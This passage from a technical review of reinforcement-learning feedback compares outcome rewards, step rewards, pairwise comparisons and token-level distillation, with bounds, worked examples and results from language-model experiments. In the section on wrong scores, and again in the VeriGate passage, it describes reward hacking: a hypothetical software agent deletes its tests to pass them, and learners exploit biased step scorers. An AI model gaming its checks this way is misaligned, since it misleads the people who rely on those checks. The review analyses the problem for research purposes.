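attempts, where Δ² measures how different the good and bad cases are immediately after step t. For a given number of attempts n, this means the learner can judge only the last ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/λ) steps. Emadi calls this number the *critical horizon*. With a million attempts and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps when λ = 0.9 but only 32 when λ = 0.7. Doubling the number of attempts adds fewer than seven steps even in the better case.

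Repeating attempts from the same starting point helps less than using new starting points, because attempts that share a starting point tend to succeed or fail together. In Emadi's test with a language model, extra attempts from one starting point were never worth much more than two independent attempts.

A check reduces the number of steps that information about an earlier step has to pass through. If every step blurs the traces of earlier steps equally, even spacing is best, because the hardest step to judge is always the one furthest from the next check. In a simulated 20-step process with three checks, the worst-case error was 40–47% lower with even spacing than with the other schedules Emadi tried. If some steps blur the traces more than others, the checks should be closer together around those steps.

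The next table applies the formula to a 100-step task with λ = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1. The final outcome counts as one of the verdicts.

| Interval between checks | Verdicts per attempt | Minimum attempts | Total verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps (outcome only) | 1 | 376,000 | 376,000 |
| 50 steps | 2 | 1,940 | 3,900 |
| 25 steps | 4 | 139 | 560 |
| 10 steps | 10 | 29 | 290 |
| 1 step | 100 | 11 | 1,100 |

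A single check at the midpoint reduces the number of attempts almost 200-fold. If every verdict takes the same effort, the best interval between checks is 1/ln(1/λ), or about 9.5 steps. More frequent checks still save attempts, but they require more verdicts in total.

For a fixed number of attempts, the longest acceptable interval between checks is also fixed, so a task that is twice as long needs about twice as many checks per attempt. Emadi proves that even if the number of attempts may grow as a power of the task length H, the number of checks must grow at least as fast as H/log H.

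However, the formula describes how hard it is to identify a bad step, not how much reward the step loses. In the example above, starting off track lowers the final success rate by only 0.6 percentage points. More generally, with a million attempts, a step beyond the critical horizon changes the success rate by less than about a tenth of a percentage point. An agent that follows the same rule at every step can also learn from mistakes near the end of an attempt and avoid them at the beginning. The exponential growth is therefore a serious obstacle to diagnosing failures but a smaller one to training a good policy.

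Scoring single steps also requires that a supervisor can check them. Emadi points out that a proof step can look wrong but turn out to be valid in context, so a supervisor who checks too early may reject good work.

### Experiments with language models

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on step scores. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and people labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 of the solutions. The researchers used these labels to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts scores. They trained a second reward model to predict only whether the final answer was right. They then used each reward model to pick the best of many solutions to every test problem.

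The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The one trained on outcomes did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On newer questions from science exams and mathematics competitions, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

The two training sets were not comparable, because the outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions and the step labels came from solutions chosen to be hard to judge. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second test with smaller models, in which the large step-trained model supplied all the labels except the automatic answer checks. They trained each small model on the same solutions but with a different kind of label. Step labels gave the best results for every amount of data. The large model's labels for whole solutions came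 second, and automatic checks of the final answer came third, partly because they accept solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. Step labels therefore gave the same information as an outcome label for a correct solution, and added only the location of the first mistake for an incorrect one. If no automatic check exists, step labels may take no more human time than outcome labels, since a person usually has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong.

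This experiment tested how well a model can judge finished work. Lightman and colleagues did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result does not show that step rewards produce better agents. They also note that an earlier comparison on easier problems found little difference between the two kinds of label.

Later work showed that outcome rewards can be enough to train a strong reasoning model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, as trained with outcome rewards only. This fits the theory if the starting model already solves some of the problems. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to produce and scale when an automatic checker exists, while step rewards give denser feedback but are harder to collect and easier to exploit.

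Outcome rewards give no direction when every attempt fails. Many training methods compare a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a group with identical scores. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds step scores to break such ties. It adjusts these scores according to the outcome, because automatic step scorers can give high marks to wrong solutions that read well. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise combines step scores with checked outcomes. Its reasoning is that a step scorer is a trained model with biases that a learner can exploit, whereas a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to cheat.

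The weights in such a mixture can reverse the ranking of two solutions. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares several mixtures for a small language model learning mathematics. The step score is the fraction of steps that match an expected intermediate calculation. Suppose one solution has nine of ten steps right but ends with the wrong answer, while another reaches the right answer by a route that matches none of the expected calculations. With 90% of the weight on steps, the wrong solution earns 0.81 and the right one 0.1. With 10% on steps, they earn 0.09 and 0.9.

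### What wrong scores do

Random errors in the scores are relatively harmless. If a checker gives the wrong verdict in a random 10% of cases, the gap in average score between a good and a bad policy shrinks to 80% of its true size. The learner then needs roughly 1.6 times as many attempts, but the best policy still has the highest average score.

Systematic errors are much worse, because maximizing the score leads a learner to exploit them. Suppose a software agent can pass its tests either by fixing the bug, which works 80% of the time, or by deleting the tests, which always works. Deleting the tests scores higher but fixes nothing, and more attempts only provide stronger evidence that it scores higher. An agent that copied an expert would not learn to delete tests unless the expert did so.

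Step scores allow more errors of this kind. Many automatic methods pause an attempt, let a reference agent finish it several times, and use the fraction of successes as the score for that step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly defines step rewards as the estimated chance of a correct final answer, and adds them up over the attempt. Jia and colleagues prove that adding up such estimates can favor a policy that loses a third of the possible reward, even if every estimate is exact.

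Suppose a bug has two fixes. A quick workaround succeeds 60% of the time, whatever the agent does next. Rewriting the function always succeeds if the next step is right, but the reference agent usually gets that step wrong, so it succeeds only 10% of the time. The reference agent chooses between the fixes at random, so its initial chance of success is 35%.

| | Workaround | Rewrite, followed by the right step |
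|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sum of the estimates | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| Sum of the changes in the estimate | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 |

Adding up the estimates favors the workaround because it looks promising for longer. Rewarding each step for how much it changes the estimate fixes this. The changes add up to the final chance of success minus the starting chance, which is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest total is the most likely to succeed. Jia and colleagues prove that this works with any reference agent, even a poor one.

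The estimates still have to be accurate, because their errors add up over the attempt. If the step scores have a typical error of e, measured as a root mean square over well-covered data, then under Jia and colleagues' bound they add at most 2H·√K·e to the regret. With H = 100 and K = 2, keeping this below 0.1 requires a typical error below about 0.00035. Scores based on a few trial completions per step are far less accurate, although errors in differing directions would add less regret than the bound allows.

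*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives a general condition for safe step rewards. In every situation, the actions that maximize the total step reward must be among those that maximize the final outcome. The individual scores can be wrong as long as this holds. One way to guarantee it is *potential-based shaping*, which supplements the outcome reward with the change in some measure of progress. For example, a robot might gain points for moving towards its goal and lose the same number for moving away, so that going in circles earns nothing.

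The researchers tested the condition on a task in which an agent uses tools to identify a hidden target. Each tool gives uncertain evidence and carries a penalty, and the agent decides when to stop and answer. The task is small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. Agents trained on the final outcome behaved most like this policy. Agents whose step rewards measured only immediate progress behaved most like a short-sighted rule that looks one tool ahead. In debugging, for example, such a rule can undervalue a log file that identifies a bug only when combined with a second log file. Shaped step rewards that met the condition led to nearly the same behavior as outcome rewards.

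Wu and colleagues then counted later progress towards the reward for an action. They varied the share of its value that this progress kept for each step of delay, from none to all. Somewhere between 50% and 70%, the agents began to agree more often with the best policy than with the short-sighted rule. Somewhere between 90% and 95%, the step rewards no longer favored wrong actions in any test situation, and further increases made little difference to the agents' behavior. The contrast between outcome rewards and short-sighted step rewards also appeared in a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters that read tool descriptions in ordinary English. These were small tasks with hand-written scoring rules, so they don't show how often a learned step scorer would meet the condition on open-ended work.

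## Comparisons between two attempts

Many tasks have no scoring rule. A test suite can check whether a patch works but not whether the code is easy to read. Two reviewers may give the same patch 6 and 8 out of 10 but still agree that it is better than another patch. Chatbot developers rely on such comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A comparison seems to give the learner less information than a score, but in theory the loss is often small, as long as reviewers are neither too inconsistent nor too predictable.

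### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, an agent needs a model of how people make them. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that every attempt has a reward, and that a reviewer prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability

1/(1 + exp(−γ(R_A − R_B))).

Here R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two attempts, and γ describes how sensitive the reviewer is to the difference. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and rises towards 100% as A's reward rises above B's.

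For example, suppose γ = 1 and the reward is 0 for a patch that fixes nothing, 1 for a partial fix and 3 for a full fix. The reviewer then prefers the partial fix to no fix 73% of the time, the full fix to the partial one 88% of the time, and the full fix to no fix 95% of the time.

The learner has to infer the rewards from the verdicts. Suppose 73 out of 100 reviewers prefer the partial fix to no fix. A reward function that gives the partial fix 1 point more than no fix has an average log loss of 0.58 on these verdicts. A function that gives them equal rewards has a loss of 0.69. One that gives the partial fix 3 points more has a loss of 0.86, because it makes the 27 dissenting verdicts very unlikely. The learner chooses the function with the lowest loss over all pairs, uses it to predict the rewards of other attempts, and trains a policy on the predictions.

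Both Chen and colleagues and Ren and Xie adapt their methods for outcome scores to comparisons, with few other changes, by replacing the squared error between predicted and recorded scores with log loss on the verdicts.

### What comparisons cannot identify

Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. This is usually harmless, because the constant changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. With comparisons alone, however, Chen and colleagues' optimistic algorithm could assign a high reward to every attempt. They therefore pair each new attempt with one from a fixed reference policy, and make the algorithm optimistic only about the difference in reward between the two.

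A constant added to every step's reward can also do harm if reviewers compare short clips of equal length but the learner adds up rewards over whole attempts. Adding or subtracting 0.1 at every step doesn't affect the comparisons, but adding it rewards an agent for taking longer, and subtracting it rewards the agent for stopping early.

The order of the rewards is also easier to learn than the sizes of the differences between them. Suppose a software agent can either submit the partial fix or try for the full one, which works 40% of the time and otherwise fixes nothing. With the rewards above, trying for the full fix is better because it earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points on average. But if reviewers always preferred the better patch, their verdicts would show only the order of the three patches. The partial fix might be worth a tenth of the full one or nine tenths, so the learner could not tell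 whether to take the risk. Occasional disagreements help show how close two patches are in value.

The learner also has to know the curve that links rewards to preferences. The same 73%, 88% and 95% would also fit a curve on which the partial fix is worth 45% of the full one, in which case the agent should submit the partial fix. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that either problem can make it impossible to identify the best policy. An unknown curve can make it impossible even when there are only two candidate curves.

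### Turning comparisons into rewards

If neither problem arises, many existing reinforcement learning algorithms can learn from comparisons. Wang and colleagues place an interface between the algorithm and the reviewer:

1. A random policy makes one attempt, which serves as a fixed reference.
2. The interface keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit the verdicts so far.
3. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new attempt, the interface checks whether the functions on the list roughly agree on how much better or worse it is than the reference. If they do, the interface returns that difference without asking the reviewer.
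4. If they disagree, the reviewer compares the new attempt with the reference many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a difference in reward, and removes functions that fit badly.

For instance, if the new attempt wins 88 of 100 comparisons and γ = 1, the interface reports that the attempt is 2 points better than the reference.

The algorithm needs no more attempts than it would with true rewards, as long as it can tolerate small errors in them. The number of comparisons is at most of order

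d²/(α²g²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here g is the size of error that the algorithm tolerates, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that links rewards to preferences. The *eluder dimension*, d, is roughly the number of times a new attempt can surprise the learner before it knows the reward function. The bound depends on how complicated the reward function is, not directly on how many attempts the algorithm makes.

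Comparisons can still outnumber attempts. For a task with |S| states and |A| actions where reviewers compare single steps, Wang and colleagues' bounds are on the order of H³|S||A|/ε² attempts and H²|S|²|A|²/(α²ε²) comparisons. With 72 states, two actions, a horizon H of 100 and γ = 1, the bound on comparisons is nearly 40 times the bound on attempts, ignoring constants. The interface saves the most work when the environment is complicated but the reward depends on only a few features.

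The guarantee requires that the learner's class contains the true reward function, that the learner knows the curve, and that α is above zero. It also assumes that repeated verdicts on the same pair are independent, but asking one person the same question 100 times gives much less information than asking 100 people. Wang and colleagues have a similar doubt about asking reviewers to rank K attempts at once. In their model, ranking divides the number of queries by up to about K, but only if a reviewer who sees several copies of the same two attempts judges each pair independently. They also propose an algorithm that compares each new attempt with the reference only once. Its bound on comparisons depends on how hard the environment is to learn as well as on the reward function.

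### Comparisons and the horizon

The bounds for outcome scores in the previous section largely carry over to comparisons. When the total reward is at most 1, Chen and colleagues' method needs on the order of coverability × H³/ε² comparisons. This matches their bound for scored attempts, but each comparison uses two attempts. For fixed data with a reward of up to 1 per step, Ren and Xie's bound is on the order of K·H⁴/ε², the same as for outcome scores.

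Jia and colleagues also show that good coverage of single states and actions is enough for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward function. Earlier analyses of this method required good coverage of whole trajectories. As before, the improvement disappears for a language model whose state is its whole history.

The bounds also contain a factor that depends on the Bradley-Terry model. This factor can be very large when reviewers almost always prefer one of the two attempts, though theorists often treat it as a constant.

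### When one attempt almost always wins

The following table shows how many independent verdicts it takes to measure the difference between two attempts to within about 0.1 points, with γ = 1.

| Difference in reward | Chance that the better attempt wins | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |
| 100 | almost exactly 100% | 3 × 10⁴⁵ |

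When the rewards of two attempts differ by 10 points, the worse attempt wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. The learner has to see about 100 of these wins to estimate how rare they are, and therefore how large the difference is. The last column equals 100 × (2 + e^D + e^(−D)), where D is the difference in reward.

Ren and Xie's bound contains a similar factor, which multiplies the number of comparisons by about 2e^H when γ = 1. That is 44,000 at H = 10 and 5 × 10⁴³ at H = 100. Their theorem keeps the H⁴ rate only because they treat this factor as a constant. The factor is still about 100,000 at H = 100 if reviewers are less sensitive (γ = 0.01), because they can hardly tell apart two attempts that differ by one point. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the total reward is at most 1 however long the task is, so the factor depends only on γ.

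These bounds allow for the worst possible pair, and a learner can often avoid such pairs. Suppose two attempts differ by 10 points, and four others lie between them at intervals of 2 points. Measuring the full difference by comparing neighbors takes about 24,000 verdicts, while comparing the two attempts directly takes 2.2 million for the same precision.

The learner doesn't always need to know the size of the difference either. If an attempt can only succeed or fail, the order is enough, and predictable reviewers are an advantage. The difficulty is that many pairs contain two failures or two successes. If an agent succeeds in one attempt in ten, 82% of randomly chosen pairs are like this.

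### Choosing which pairs to compare

A learner can save the reviewer's time by requesting comparisons only for pairs of attempts whose result it cannot predict. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) proposes a method for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. In each round, the current policy and the previous round's policy make one attempt each. The learner then randomly draws pairs of reward functions that are plausible given the verdicts so far, and uses each function to calculate the difference in reward between the two attempts. It requests a comparison only if the two functions in a pair give differences that are, on average, more than a threshold apart.

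Wu and Sun advise against the practice, used in some earlier methods, of drawing both attempts from the same policy. As a policy becomes more predictable, its attempts become more alike, and comparing them provides less information.

The threshold sets the balance between reviewing effort and performance during training. Over T rounds, a threshold of T^(−β), with β between 0 and 1/2, gives total regret of order T^(1−β) and requires on the order of T^(2β) comparisons. Regret here is the shortfall of both policies, summed over all rounds. Ignoring all other factors, 10,000 rounds with 100 comparisons give a total regret of about 1,000, or 0.1 per round. Requesting a comparison in every round takes a hundred times as many comparisons and divides the regret by ten, to about 100, or 0.01 per round.

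No algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in T in general. Wu and Sun take this lower bound from Sekhari and colleagues, who proved it for single-step tasks. Wu and Sun's upper bounds also grow quickly with the horizon H. One term in the regret bound grows as H^(11/2), which is 10¹¹ when H is 100, and the bound on comparisons grows with the square of 2 + e^H + e^(−H). Wu and Sun note that the dependence on quantities other than T may be looser than necessary.

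### Are people better at comparing than at scoring?

One argument for comparisons is that reviewers use scales differently. If one reviewer gives every patch 2 points more than another does, the two will still agree on which of two patches is better. This advantage disappears if the same reviewer scores both patches, because subtracting one score from the other removes the 2 points. The scores also show how much better one patch is. A comparison is then more reliable only if seeing the patches side by side helps the reviewer judge them.

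Studies report moderate to good agreement among people comparing two attempts. According to *MindTailor* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that people agreed on about 63% of comparisons with ties included and about 81% with ties excluded. For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters each compared 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators followed a protocol with four criteria and scored 0.71 on the same measure. They gave identical labels to 70 of 100 pairs and three different labels to five.

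These figures depend on which pairs the researchers chose. Under the Bradley-Terry model with γ = 1, two equally careful reviewers agree 61% of the time if the attempts differ by 1 point, and 99% of the time if they differ by 5. If a learner queries only uncertain pairs, reviewers may therefore disagree more often, even though they are no less careful.

Agreement on single attempts can be just as high. *Frankentext* (2025) had three annotators judge 30 long stories one at a time, and their raw agreement ranged from 67% to 97% depending on the question. It also had three annotators compare 20 pairs of stories, but it measured their agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, so the two results are not comparable. Without that correction, agreement can look high because almost every story gets the same label. Two people who each labeled a random 95% of stories coherent would agree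 about 90% of the time.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) gives some evidence against comparisons. The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to human comparisons of texts and had a language model score the same texts directly. They then selected pairs that the two methods ranked in opposite orders and showed them to four annotators, who did not know which method had produced which ranking. Leaving aside ties, the annotators agreed with the language model's scores in all but one case. But the study compared a model's scores with people's comparisons, so it doesn't show whether people's own scores would be better than their comparisons.

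Stronger AI models can also act as reviewers. In *MindTailor*, pairs of language models gave the same verdict on 66–76% of comparisons when ties were included and 82–91% when they were not, about as often as Zheng and colleagues' human reviewers agreed with each other. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, a model agreed with the majority of human raters on 81% of pairs. But models may agree with each other because they share biases.

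None of this evidence comes from long agent transcripts. To compare two 80-step attempts at fixing a bug, a reviewer has to follow both and remember the first while reading the second. Any benefit of seeing short answers side by side may disappear at this length, so the idea that comparisons are more reliable than scores remains an assumption for such tasks.

### Inconsistent reviewers

Careless reviewers distort a learner's estimates of how much attempts differ. If half the reviewers choose at random, the better attempt wins at most 75% of the time, so a learner that assumes γ = 1 for everyone concludes that no two attempts differ by more than about 1.1 points. With enough data, it still ranks attempts correctly, but it may misjudge choices such as the one between a partial fix and a risky full fix.

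A single reward function also obscures differences in taste. If 60% of reviewers prefer short code and 40% prefer detailed comments, the fitted reward is 0.4 points higher for short code. The gap would be the same if every reviewer slightly preferred short code. An agent that maximizes this reward always writes short code, however strongly the minority prefers detailed comments.

Some sets of preferences do not fit any reward function. Suppose one reviewer ranks three patches A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each reviewer is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three patches the same reward. The psychologist Amos Tversky found in experiments published in 1969 that a single person's preferences can also form such a cycle.

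For these cases, Wang and colleagues replace the best policy with the *von Neumann winner*, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. In the example, it chooses each of the three patches a third of the time. Two copies of the learner find it by competing, with each earning a point when the reviewer prefers its attempt. If the verdict depends only on how the attempts end, each copy can run an existing algorithm for rewards that change from one attempt to the next.

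If a single reward function explains the preferences and actions have predictable results, the von Neumann winner is also the policy with the highest reward. When results are unpredictable, the two can differ. Suppose a safe policy always scores 5 points, while a risky one scores 6 points in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest. A reviewer who always prefers the higher-scoring attempt chooses the risky policy 60% of the time, so it is the von Neumann winner even though it averages only 3.6 points.

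## How much information a label carries

Bits, one of the units the first section uses to measure oversight, measure how much information a label can carry. Bit counts set a minimum on the number of labels a learner needs, and they have become a popular argument for detailed feedback. But they are a poor guide to which kind of feedback works best, because many of the bits in detailed feedback are irrelevant or repeated.

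### The ceiling for each kind of label

The *entropy* of a label measures how uncertain the learner is about it in advance. If the possible labels have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

−(p₁·log₂ p₁ + p₂·log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. On average, a label can't give the learner more information than its entropy, because the learner gains nothing from what it could already predict.

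A pass-or-fail score therefore carries at most 1 bit, and it reaches that maximum only when the learner succeeds half the time. The maximum falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and about 0.08 bits at 1%, because nearly every score is a fail, as the learner expected. For the first guess at the lock with 20 switches, the maximum is about 0.00002 bits.

A comparison without ties also carries at most 1 bit, and less when reviewers are inconsistent. Suppose the learner knows that two patches differ by 1 point but not which is better, and the reviewer picks the better one 73% of the time. The verdict then gives only 0.16 bits about which patch is better. The rest of its entropy comes from the reviewer's randomness.

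If there are A possible actions, a correction carries at most log₂ A bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 actions. A demonstration contains H actions, so it carries at most H log₂ A bits.

In the running example, picking one policy out of e⁵⁰ takes about 72 bits (50/ln 2). Each comparison can at best halve the number of candidates, so the learner needs at least 72 comparisons, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

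| Label | Most bits it can carry | Fewest labels that could supply 72 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, or pass-or-fail score at a 50% success rate | 1 | 72 |
| Pass-or-fail score at a 1% success rate | 0.08 | about 890 |
| Right-or-wrong marks on 100 steps | 100 | 1 |
| Correction among 1,000 actions | 10 | 8 |
| Demonstration of 100 such actions | 1,000 | 1 |

The estimate of one demonstration is far too low. The simplest guarantee for behavior cloning needed about 520, because it has to cover wrong policies that agree with the expert on 90% of trajectories. A demonstration has only a one-in-ten chance of ruling out such a policy, so it provides −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, regardless of its length. Ruling out all of these policies with 99% confidence takes about 79 bits, which at 0.15 bits each requires about 520 demonstrations.

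### One bit per attempt

Developers usually train language models on outcome rewards with *policy gradient* methods. After each attempt, these methods raise or lower the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in it. The size of the change depends on one number, the *advantage*, which is typically the attempt's reward minus the average for other attempts at the same problem.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, derives a limit on how much information about the reward each attempt can provide in reinforcement learning. Each update is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends only on the attempt and the current model, not on what the task rewards, so all the information about the reward must come from the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, it provides at most log₂ B bits, however long the attempt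 is. Supervised learning has a target for every token, so the usual summary is that reinforcement learning yields on the order of 1 bit per attempt, while token-by-token teaching yields on the order of T bits for T tokens.

Thinking Machines ran a mathematics experiment with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A small add-on to the network should be able to store that much, and in the test, training only an add-on of about 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole 8-billion-parameter model. In supervised learning on large datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity and performed worse than training the whole model.

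Text carries more information per token than a pass-or-fail score does, and the gap is largest for long tasks. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a token of ordinary text carries at most about 16 bits, and about 3 bits once a model has learned to predict most text. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit for a whole attempt, whether the attempt is 10,000 tokens long or a million. According to the same post, a model may learn much less than these maximums.

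The limit may also be specific to policy gradient methods. An agent that learned to predict the results of its commands could gain many more bits from each error message.

### Having a teacher grade every token

*On-policy distillation* combines the learner's own attempts with feedback on every token. It uses a stronger model as the teacher:

1. The learner, or student, writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given to each token, given everything before it.
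3. The score for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.08, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the two models assign the same probabilities, every score is zero. Like DAgger, the method collects feedback on states that the student reaches, but the teacher rates the student's choice instead of supplying its own. Another version takes more computation because it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

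Thinking Machines' 2025 *On-Policy Distillation* describes a student model that treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as ordinary arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the earlier mistakes.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning used 17,920 GPU hours and raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation used 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth as many, and raised it to 74.4%. That figure covers only the distillation step and leaves out the training of the teacher, a larger model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

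In one experiment, Thinking Machines used distillation to raise a student model's AIME score from 60% to 70%, and reports that supervised training would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. The distillation took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Further supervised training on answers written by a stronger model would take an estimated 1.5 × 10²¹, or 4.9 × 10²¹ including writing the answers. However, nobody ran this longer training, and the estimate extrapolates from 400,000 problems to 2 million. Supervised training also has a target for every token, so denser labels cannot explain the difference, which more likely came from the student learning from its own attempts.

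A second experiment compares dense and sparse feedback more directly. Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Training the copy also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, so it needed 50 to 100 times less computation.

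The teacher must first be trained with reinforcement learning, so producing a single model this way takes more computation than reinforcement learning alone. The method saves computation when many students share a teacher. Ten students would take eight or nine times less computation than ten separate runs of reinforcement learning.

The measured advantage is also much smaller than the ratio of T bits to 1 bit, which is in the thousands when each attempt has thousands of tokens. Even so, a good teacher clearly speeds up learning. In *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026), outcome rewards alone took far more updates to reach similar accuracy, and simply adding them to the teacher's scores brought only marginal gains.

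### Bits that are irrelevant to the task

A worked solution to a mathematics problem contains the steps to the answer, but also the author's choice of words and layout. A model trained to predict every token has to learn all of these.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model needs to store. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems but allowed only 13 numbers to change. At 16 bits each, the whole update takes 208 bits. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on solutions raised it to only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

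The proposed explanation is that a demonstration does not show which of its features matter, so training pushes the model to store them all. With rewards, useful features correlate with success over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant ones average out. The 13-number model received at most 90,000 bits of reward, from 7,500 problems with four attempts each and three passes through the data, and a few hundred bits were enough to store what it needed.

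The comparison is imperfect because the model did not write the supervised solutions itself, and Morris and colleagues note that training on its own outputs might work differently. Part of the 15-point gain may also come from adapting to the test's format, since the untrained model already scored 88% on the same kind of problem in another set-up.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a more speculative version of the same argument. It argues that rewards provide few bits, but all of them concern success at the task, and a model that can almost do the task already needs only a few. Teaching a model language from scratch would take far more bits than rewards can supply. A capable model can improve quickly. For example, the largest model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* went from 70.1% to 85.1% on the AIME in 170 updates, using 3,995 problems with checkable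 answers.

### Training on fewer tokens

Removing labels from a data set cannot add information to it, so if the number of bits determined how well a student learned, discarding some of the teacher's scores should never help.

In *DIAL-OPD*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a student model with 0.6 billion parameters on a random 80% of the tokens in each of its answers. The model scored 38.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 30.2% when it trained on all the tokens. Every share they tried from 40% to 90% gave better results than the full set.

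They suggest that a small student cannot absorb so many noisy scores. The teacher in this test had 4 billion parameters. When the student was the same size, discarding tokens made much less difference. It scored 71.2% with all the tokens, 72.6% with 30% of them and 70.6% with 10% of them.

The tokens with the largest scores were not always the most useful. A token to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.001 and the student 0.0001 has the same score as one with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.08, even though the teacher would almost never produce the first. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the 10% of tokens with the largest positive or negative scores, both models gave about a fifth of them very low probabilities. Replacing these with other high-scoring tokens raised accuracy from 25.6% to 38.4%.

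In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on only one or two tokens per answer, about 0.05% of the total. Training on a single random token improved the student in all nine teacher-student pairs tested. Training on the tokens where teacher and student differed most matched or beat training on every token in most cases. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that distillation can also work with 1% of the tokens.

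Even so, one label per answer may not always be enough. The teacher has to grade every token to find the most extreme one. The choice of token also provides information, which can be up to 11 bits when there are 2,000 positions to choose from.

### Labels that repeat each other

Ten labels carry ten times as much information as one only if they are independent. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) measured how much the information in an answer's labels overlaps. They saved 64 of a student model's answers to one mathematics problem and trained the student on only the first part of each. Lengthening this part from 1,024 tokens to as many as 7,168 improved the student's results on other problems only slightly.

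One possible reason was that late tokens are harder to learn from. To test this, they divided the first 4,096 tokens of each answer into four equal blocks and trained a separate copy of the student on each block. Every copy closed about 92% of the gap between student and teacher on its own block, including the last, and between 46.5% and 70.4% of the gap on the other blocks. The student could therefore learn just as well from later tokens, but much of what it learned from them overlapped with what it learned from earlier ones.

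These tests used a single problem, so the amount of overlap may differ on other problems. But Yao and colleagues also used the idea in ordinary training, by cutting off the student's answers at random lengths. This gave slightly higher accuracy in mathematics with about 45% of the usual computation per update, and competitive results in programming with about 60%.

### What bit counts can and cannot settle

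Counting bits can show that a plan is impossible. If an agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts, 100 pass-or-fail scores carry at most about 8 bits. That is enough to choose among about 270 equally likely policies, and no algorithm can choose among more using the scores alone.

Having enough bits does not guarantee that a learner can use them. Suppose 100 switches are set at random for each observation, and a light is on whenever an odd number of three unknown switches are up. The light is on half the time, so each observation carries a full bit. About 25 observations are enough to identify the three switches if the learner checks all 161,700 sets of three. But the position of any one switch, or any two, gives no information about the light, so a learner that improves by small adjustments cannot tell whether it is getting closer. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions,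 But Differently* (2025) proves a related result for the networks behind language models. When only the final answer earns a reward, the policy gradient can contain almost no information about which inputs matter.

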